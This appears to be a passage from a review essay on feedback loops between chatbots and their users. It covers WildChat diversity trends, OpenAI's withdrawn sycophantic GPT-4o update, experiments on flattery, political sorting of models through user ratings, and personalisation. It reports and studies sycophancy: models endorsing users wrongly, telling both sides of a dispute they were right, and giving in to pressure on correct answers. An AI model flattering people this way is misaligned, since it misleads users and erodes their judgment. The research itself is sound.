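An earlier version of the simulation shows how easily a design choice can produce lock-in. In that version, agents edited a shared list of 100 statements after talking to a tutor. In two of three runs, the list collapsed into a single topic, which was research integrity in one run and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. The software deleted the lowest-ranked statements whenever the list grew too long. When Qiu and colleagues removed this rule, the lock-in disappeared. They reported this and dropped the design. The final simulation illustrates how a population might converge, but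 it is weak evidence that people would converge in practice.

### A year of conversations

The real-world data come from WildChat, which Jiang and colleagues also used for their open-ended queries. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the collection by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations. Qiu and colleagues used a version with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They excluded 97,809 conversations with near-identical openings, most of which seemed to come from software using the site as a free service.

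A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "government research" and "pregnancy", from the conversations. A clustering program then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. The main analysis measures how varied the concepts that the researchers call value-laden are in what users write. These are the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

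Their measure of variety, lineage diversity, starts by drawing two concepts at random from users' messages and finding the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. It then divides the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch, averages this ratio over all pairs, and converts the average to a logarithmic scale:

*D* = 1 − log(average ratio) / log(size of tree).

In a tree of a million concepts, two unrelated concepts have no branch in common smaller than the whole tree, so the ratio is 1. *D* is 1 if every pair is like this, 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

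Because the ratio for an identical pair is so large, a few repetitions can dominate the average. If 1% of pairs are identical and the other 99% are completely unrelated, *D* falls to 0.33. The measure therefore behaves much like collision probability. One popular prompt that the filter missed could noticeably lower *D*, even if other users' interests were as broad as before.

Over the year, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. For concepts of all kinds, variety among GPT-3.5 users fell when the analysis included the suspected automated messages and rose when it left them out.

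Next they tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to an updated model. The usable data included one such switch for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. They used a regression kink design, which fits a curve on each side of the switch and compares the slopes where the curves meet. The idea is that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests the switch caused it.

On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. The other measures mostly showed the same result for two of the switches. For the third, the January 2024 update of GPT-3.5, only two of the six combinations of measure and data showed a significant downward bend, and one showed an upward bend.

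The trend can bend downwards while people's messages are still becoming more varied, for example if variety had been rising by 0.02 a month and then rose by 0.01 a month. The paper's abstract describes sudden but sustained drops, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

A final analysis tracked individual users, which guards against the possibility that each new version attracted different people. It covered the most active 1% of users (181 to 272 people, depending on the measure) and controlled for language, date, conversation length and several other factors. All six estimates linked model updates to lower variety, but only two were significant (*p* = 0.035 and *p* = 0.030), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The estimate for the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07), and the other three were far from significant.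 The consistent direction of the six estimates is mildly encouraging for the hypothesis, but the measures overlap heavily, so they are not six separate confirmations.

### What else changed when the models did

The updates also changed what the models could do. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gained the ability to call outside programs and followed developers' standing instructions more reliably, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes a version of GPT-4 that completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and a version of GPT-3.5 that kept to requested formats more accurately. People may use a model more for work it has become better at, which would make their messages less varied without any change in their beliefs. This explanation is less convincing for moral and political concepts than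 for concepts in general, but it could still apply to them because novelists and students also write about morality and politics.

The users were also unusual. Ai2, the institute behind the dataset, warns that the site mainly attracted developers and others connected with IT, and that its anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe the data as free of self-selection bias. Users could also move between the two models. GPT-4 was missing from the data for four months in 2023, and some of its users may have switched to GPT-3.5 and discussed the same topics there. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have divided their tasks between the models, but doubt that this fully explains the opposite trends in value-laden variety.

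News could also explain the changes in trend, since a war or an election can shift what people ask about overnight. With only three switches, one coincidence could account for a third of the evidence. Repeating the test with other dates in place of the switches, as Yakura and colleagues did for ChatGPT's launch, would show how often the trend changes without a switch.

Even if the updates had a real effect, that would not establish the full loop. The site reached the models through OpenAI's interface for developers, and OpenAI said in announcements in 2023 and 2024 that it does not train on data from that interface, at least by default. Qiu and colleagues reply that WildChat users may resemble ChatGPT users in general, whose conversations could have influenced the updates. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much new user data each update contained, and a model retrained without any could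 have changed people's messages just as much.

The logs also record what people typed, which is only loosely related to what they believe. Someone revising for an exam on the French Revolution may write about nothing else for a week without changing their opinions. Lock-in concerns beliefs that resist evidence, and the WildChat analysis cannot measure whether users' beliefs do.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, come closer to observing mutual influence. They fit a statistical model to chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. In this model, the effects of user and chatbot on each other accumulate and decay. But these people are far from typical users, and influence within a conversation is a different process from a new version of a chatbot learning from its users.

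### The experiment that could decide

Qiu and colleagues call for randomised experiments and think that AI companies are best placed to run them. They also suggest a cheaper option for outsiders, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others. This would test whether the answers change people, as laboratory experiments already suggest they can. To test the feedback loop, the altered answers would also have to depend on what the same users had written earlier.

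A decisive test would compare two groups of users over several months. One group would use a model that is regularly retrained on its own users' conversations. The other would use a model that is updated on the same dates and is equally capable, but is trained on text that no participant had influenced. New features, news and the passing of time would affect both groups alike, so a larger loss of variety in the first group would be due to the feedback between the model and its users.

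Randomising individual users would not be enough, because people who share a retrained model affect one another through it. With only one model per condition, the experiment would have one independent case in each, however many people took part. The researchers would need many separate pools of users, such as 20 groups of 500, each with its own copy of the model, and would have to assign whole pools to each condition.

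Researchers would also need to survey participants' beliefs away from the chatbot, before and after. At the end, they could give everyone the same strong evidence against a common false belief. The lock-in hypothesis predicts that people in the feedback pools will have grown more alike and more confident, and that the evidence will change their minds less. If they had only grown more alike, the result would show homogenisation without lock-in.

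## Models trained on their users' ratings

The analysis of WildChat could not determine whether updated versions of ChatGPT had learned from its users, because OpenAI rarely discloses what goes into its updates. It made an exception for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days and then explained how users' ratings had contributed. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with its users or praises them more than it should.

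### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

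Changing the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer a model learns to prefer, even if every score stays the same. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.3 lower on users' ratings. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on ratings, the frank answer is 0.10 ahead. With equal weights, it is 0.05 behind. Under ideal preference optimisation, starting from an even split and with β at 0.1, the share of frank answers would be 73% with the first weighting and 38% with the second.

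OpenAI's pre-release checks relied partly on the same kind of evidence. It gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good, though some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because users liked it. Ratings therefore influenced both training and the release decision, so a fault that users liked could get past both.

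OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The episode is direct evidence that a widely used chatbot was trained on ratings from real users, and fairly good evidence that those ratings changed how it behaved. It is weaker evidence of how large their effect was, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode also covers only one round of the feedback loop, because OpenAI reversed the update before another model could learn from people's reactions to it.

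### Why flattery earns good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common flattery is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

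The models were also more approving than people when answering general requests for advice, but that comparison covers only answers with a clear verdict, which the typical model gave in 885 of 3,027 cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared replies that endorsed a person's behaviour with replies that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows the effect of an endorsing reply.

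| Measure | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |

For real conflicts, the changes were about one point and half a point on the seven-point scales. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

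Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality, and said they were more likely to return to the same source for advice. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues established this incentive but did not train a model on the ratings to test its effect.

Because the experiments had no neutral replies, some of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral option in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose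 it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That will help only if people tire of flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,364 participants, some people discussed personal problems with the same assistant every other day for three weeks. Those with the flattering assistant kept rating its conversations as more helpful and increasingly felt that it understood them. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but a rating of the chatbot would not measure that.

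Flattery may raise a model's ratings only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

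| Version | Still correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% |
| Ordinary | 60% |
| Mildly flattering | 45% |
| Strongly flattering | 9% |

Participants were least satisfied with the accuracy-first version, which scored 3.76 out of 5 against 4.41 for the ordinary version. But the flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on three sets of questions. Training on such ratings could therefore make a frank model more flattering but have little further effect on an already agreeable one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest preference for extra flattery.

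### One manner, opposite messages

A model trained to please everyone may treat all its users the same way and still tell them opposite things. Naveed and Fain presented 1,591 personal disputes from both sides. The strongly flattering version of the model told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 63% of the disputes, compared with 25% for the ordinary version and 19% for the accuracy-first version. Ratings can therefore make a chatbot's manner more uniform while its users' opinions move further apart.

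The evidence is less clear on how far opinions move. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, covering 3,285 participants, four political topics and four models. They conclude that people's preference for flattering chatbots may create "echo chambers" that make attitudes more extreme, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. However, participants became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and only 4% with the ordinary one, so an agreeable assistant may mainly keep people from doubting their opinions.

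### When each party rates its own model

Models could also diverge because different users choose different ones. If Democrats mostly rate one model and Republicans another, each model will learn from a different group's ratings. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues examine this possibility in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026). They study whether people choose models along party lines, whether their ratings would change the models, and what would happen if both continued.

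Evidence for the first step comes from an earlier experiment by several members of the same team, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose which to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The difference between the parties was 10 percentage points in an initial task and 20 in a later one that paid people for accurate answers. Across the experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

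Sorting can be much stronger when the models have an obvious slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) let people choose between chatbots designed to lean left and right. The left-leaning one was chosen by 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train two copies of the same model on simulated ratings of answers to 500 survey questions. The simulated raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three models.

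The two copies of a Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) chose different answers to 41% of the new questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS (20 billion) and 12% for Mistral (7 billion). In all 15 runs, the copy rated mostly by Democrats gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies also differed in the expected direction on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training. The copies of the other two models did so less consistently.

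The ratings were more partisan than real ones would be. Each simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer had the most support among Democrats in the survey. If 55% of Democrats favoured one answer and 45% another, every simulated Democrat would rank the first higher. Real audiences are also unlikely to be as lopsided as 90/10, and Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test.

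The strength of the training also mattered a great deal. With weaker training, the copies differed on only 3% of the questions for Qwen and 4% for Mistral. The researchers recorded only the answer each copy gave without random sampling. When two answers are almost equally likely, a very small change in their probabilities can reverse their order and count as a different answer.

### Mixing the ratings

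The most practical result concerns pooling, in which models learn from a shared population of raters. Törnberg and colleagues used copies of a still smaller Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, and gradually replaced each copy's partisan raters with raters drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of raters from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
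| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The copies' political leanings, measured by how much more popular their answers were with Democrats than with Republicans, also converged. They differed by 5.7 percentage points on average with separate raters and by 0.9 points with fully pooled raters. Many of the answers that differed at the start were therefore not strongly partisan.

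Each row of the table comes from a single run, but another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. It tested whether more ratings from the same audiences would push the copies further apart. The share of different answers rose from 20.6% with 10 raters per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The run with 20 raters differed from the table's first row only in its random seed, and its result was 5 points lower. The 28-point fall from pooling is much larger than that difference, but the increases of about 6 points from adding raters are not, so the evidence that differences accumulate with more ratings is weaker. More raters also meant more training, which could have had a similar effect.

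### Whether the gap would keep growing

For the last step, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models, all placed on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In every round, users choose a model, tending to prefer one close to their own position. A model at position *z* then moves to

*z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*,

where *f* is the average feedback from its current users, η is how strongly it learns from them, and λ is a pull back towards the centre. If a model's audience stayed at 0.32, the average for a 90/10 mix in this simulation, the model would settle at η*f*/(η + λ). That is 0.27 with the standard values of 0.05 for η and 0.01 for λ, and 0.16 if λ rises to 0.05.

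In the main simulation, small initial differences between models grew. Models that started slightly to the left attracted left-leaning users and moved further left, and the same happened on the right. Shuffling the feedback between models, so that none learned from its own audience, largely removed the differences.

The process starts only if people care enough about political fit, which the simulation represents by a number α. A simpler case with two models and two equal groups of users shows why. The models are a small distance *d* on either side of the centre, and the groups are at −0.4 and 0.4. The users who choose the right-hand model have an average position of about 0.4α*d*. That model moves further right if 0.4αη is greater than η + λ, which requires α to be above 3 with the standard values.

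Törnberg and colleagues derive values of about 1, 2, 2 and 4 from the human experiment, depending on the task and on how different they assume the models seem to users. Only the value of 4, which the main simulation uses, would start the spiral in the simpler case. If users habitually return to the same model, the spiral could start at a lower value. As with the lock-in threshold, nobody has measured the relevant quantities for a real service.

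The simulated users also never change their opinions, so the simulation covers how models might come to differ but not whether those models would then push their users further apart. The researchers have not yet tested whether people can detect the differences between the trained copies or would choose between them on that basis.

### Shared and personal assistants

Thejaswi and colleagues ask whether assistants make their users more alike. In their equations for writing style, retraining a shared assistant on its users' text does not necessarily reduce the differences between those users' styles. They also analyse the case where each writer has a personal assistant.

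Suppose one author would naturally use the first person in 80% of their paragraphs and another in 20%, and each moves halfway towards the rate of the assistant they share. They end at 85% and 55% if the assistant stays fixed at 90%, and at 65% and 35% if it learns equally from both. The gap between them is 30 points in either case.

That result requires both authors to conform equally. If only the first moves halfway, the gap between them is 65 points with the fixed assistant (85% and 20%) and 40 with the retrained one (60% and 20%). If only the second does, the gap is 25 points with the fixed assistant (80% and 55%) and 40 with the retrained one (80% and 40%). So retraining can leave people closer together or further apart than a fixed assistant would, depending on who conforms and on the assistant's initial style.

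A personal assistant learns partly from its own user and partly from the whole group. If *r* is a writer's natural rate, *P* the group's average rate and ρ the personal share of the feedback, the writer ends at

η*r* + (1 − η)*P*, where η = (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ).

Here λ is the pressure to conform, which is 0.5 in this example, and η is the share of the natural difference that survives. (Both letters had other meanings in the simulation of political sorting.)

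| Assistant | Its own rates | The authors' rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and fixed | 90% | 85% and 55% | 30 |
| Shared and retrained | 50% | 65% and 35% | 30 |
| Half personal | 60% and 40% | 70% and 30% | 40 |
| Fully personal | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 60 |

In the third row, the first author's assistant learns half from that author's 70% and half from the group's 50%, which gives 60%. Halfway between 80% and 60% is 70%, so the figures stop changing. In the last row, each assistant has come to match its user, so conforming to it no longer changes what the user writes.

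Thejaswi and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 authors and ten features. About three times as much variety remained with fully personal feedback as with fully shared feedback (0.171 against 0.057 on their measure of how much authors differ).

They treat the pressure to conform as a choice in another part of the analysis, using a fixed shared assistant. Let *b* be the benefit a writer gets from a familiar, readable style, *c* the cost of abandoning a natural style, and θ the value each writer places on differing from others. If all writers have the same values and *b* is more than twice θ, each will choose a conformity of

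(*b* − θ)/(*b* − θ + *c*),

while the level that is best for the group replaces θ with 2θ, because one writer's distinctiveness also benefits everyone else. With *b* at 3 and the other two at 1, writers move two thirds of the way to the assistant when half would be best. Their measure of variety uses squared distances, so the better choice would leave 2.25 times as much of it. They call this ratio the price of monoculture. If nobody values distinctiveness, the ratio is 1 and conformity does no harm.

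### Pooling or personalisation

The two remedies conflict. Pooling ratings made the politically trained models converge again, but in the analysis of writing style, fully pooled feedback leaves personal assistants unable to preserve differences. A provider therefore has to decide which differences to keep.

Pooling ratings does not prevent flattery, because it cannot cancel out a preference that most raters share. If a company combines all the ratings it receives, the most active group will have the most influence, and preference optimisation can turn a modest majority into near-total dominance. If rival companies attract supporters of different parties, pooling within each company will not make their models more alike. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits, but they acknowledge that companies have reasons to protect their data and cater to existing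 users.

OpenAI proposed more personalisation after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It argued that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and planned to let them choose between several personalities. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall sees a similar appeal in models with different political views, because people would feel less coerced. But he also asks whether it is good for a model chosen for its values to tell people only what they already believe.

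A single model can also learn to answer users differently depending on their party. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced ratings that named each rater's party, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, compared with only 3–4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the main experiment, Mistral's copies had diverged least and Qwen's most, so personalisation might partly replace divergence between models. However, this test had only one run per model.

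Commercial chatbots also adapt to their users' politics, sometimes when users haven't stated them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, report that models adjust their political answers to the person who seems to be asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their politics over four messages about abortion. Most systems accommodated liberal users more readily than conservative ones. Claude stayed neutral with strongly conservative users until the last message, while Grok argued against strongly liberal ones.

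The equations for writing style leave out the main danger of personalisation, because they assume that a writer's natural preference never changes and that a personal assistant learns it accurately. Suppose instead that each fully personal assistant goes 5 points further than its user in the direction the user already leans. The two authors then end at 85% and 15%, a gap of 70 points, compared with 60 without any assistant.

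Opinions could become stronger in a similar way. Chandra and colleagues' simulation of a flattering chatbot found that even a rational user can become overconfident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) finds that this can also happen when a chatbot chooses examples that fit what the user already thinks. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a diet works for everyone and that it works for half of those who try it. Each success story is twice as likely if the diet works for everyone. A user who took five such stories as a random sample would raise their confidence that it does from 50% to 97%, even if the chatbot had left out five failures.

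Personalisation therefore looks safer for style than for facts or moral advice. It does no harm if two people's assistants punctuate differently, but they should not tell both people in a quarrel that they were right. A thumbs-up may be a response to an answer's tone, its accuracy or its agreement with the user, and the rating does not record which. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked their accuracy-first version because it disagreed with them or because of how it disagreed.

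In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply separately from whether it endorsed the user. Endorsing replies earned higher quality ratings, while warmth had no significant effect on those ratings. A friendlier tone may therefore not be enough to make frank advice as popular as flattery, and a company that wants its model to give such advice will probably have to accept lower ratings.
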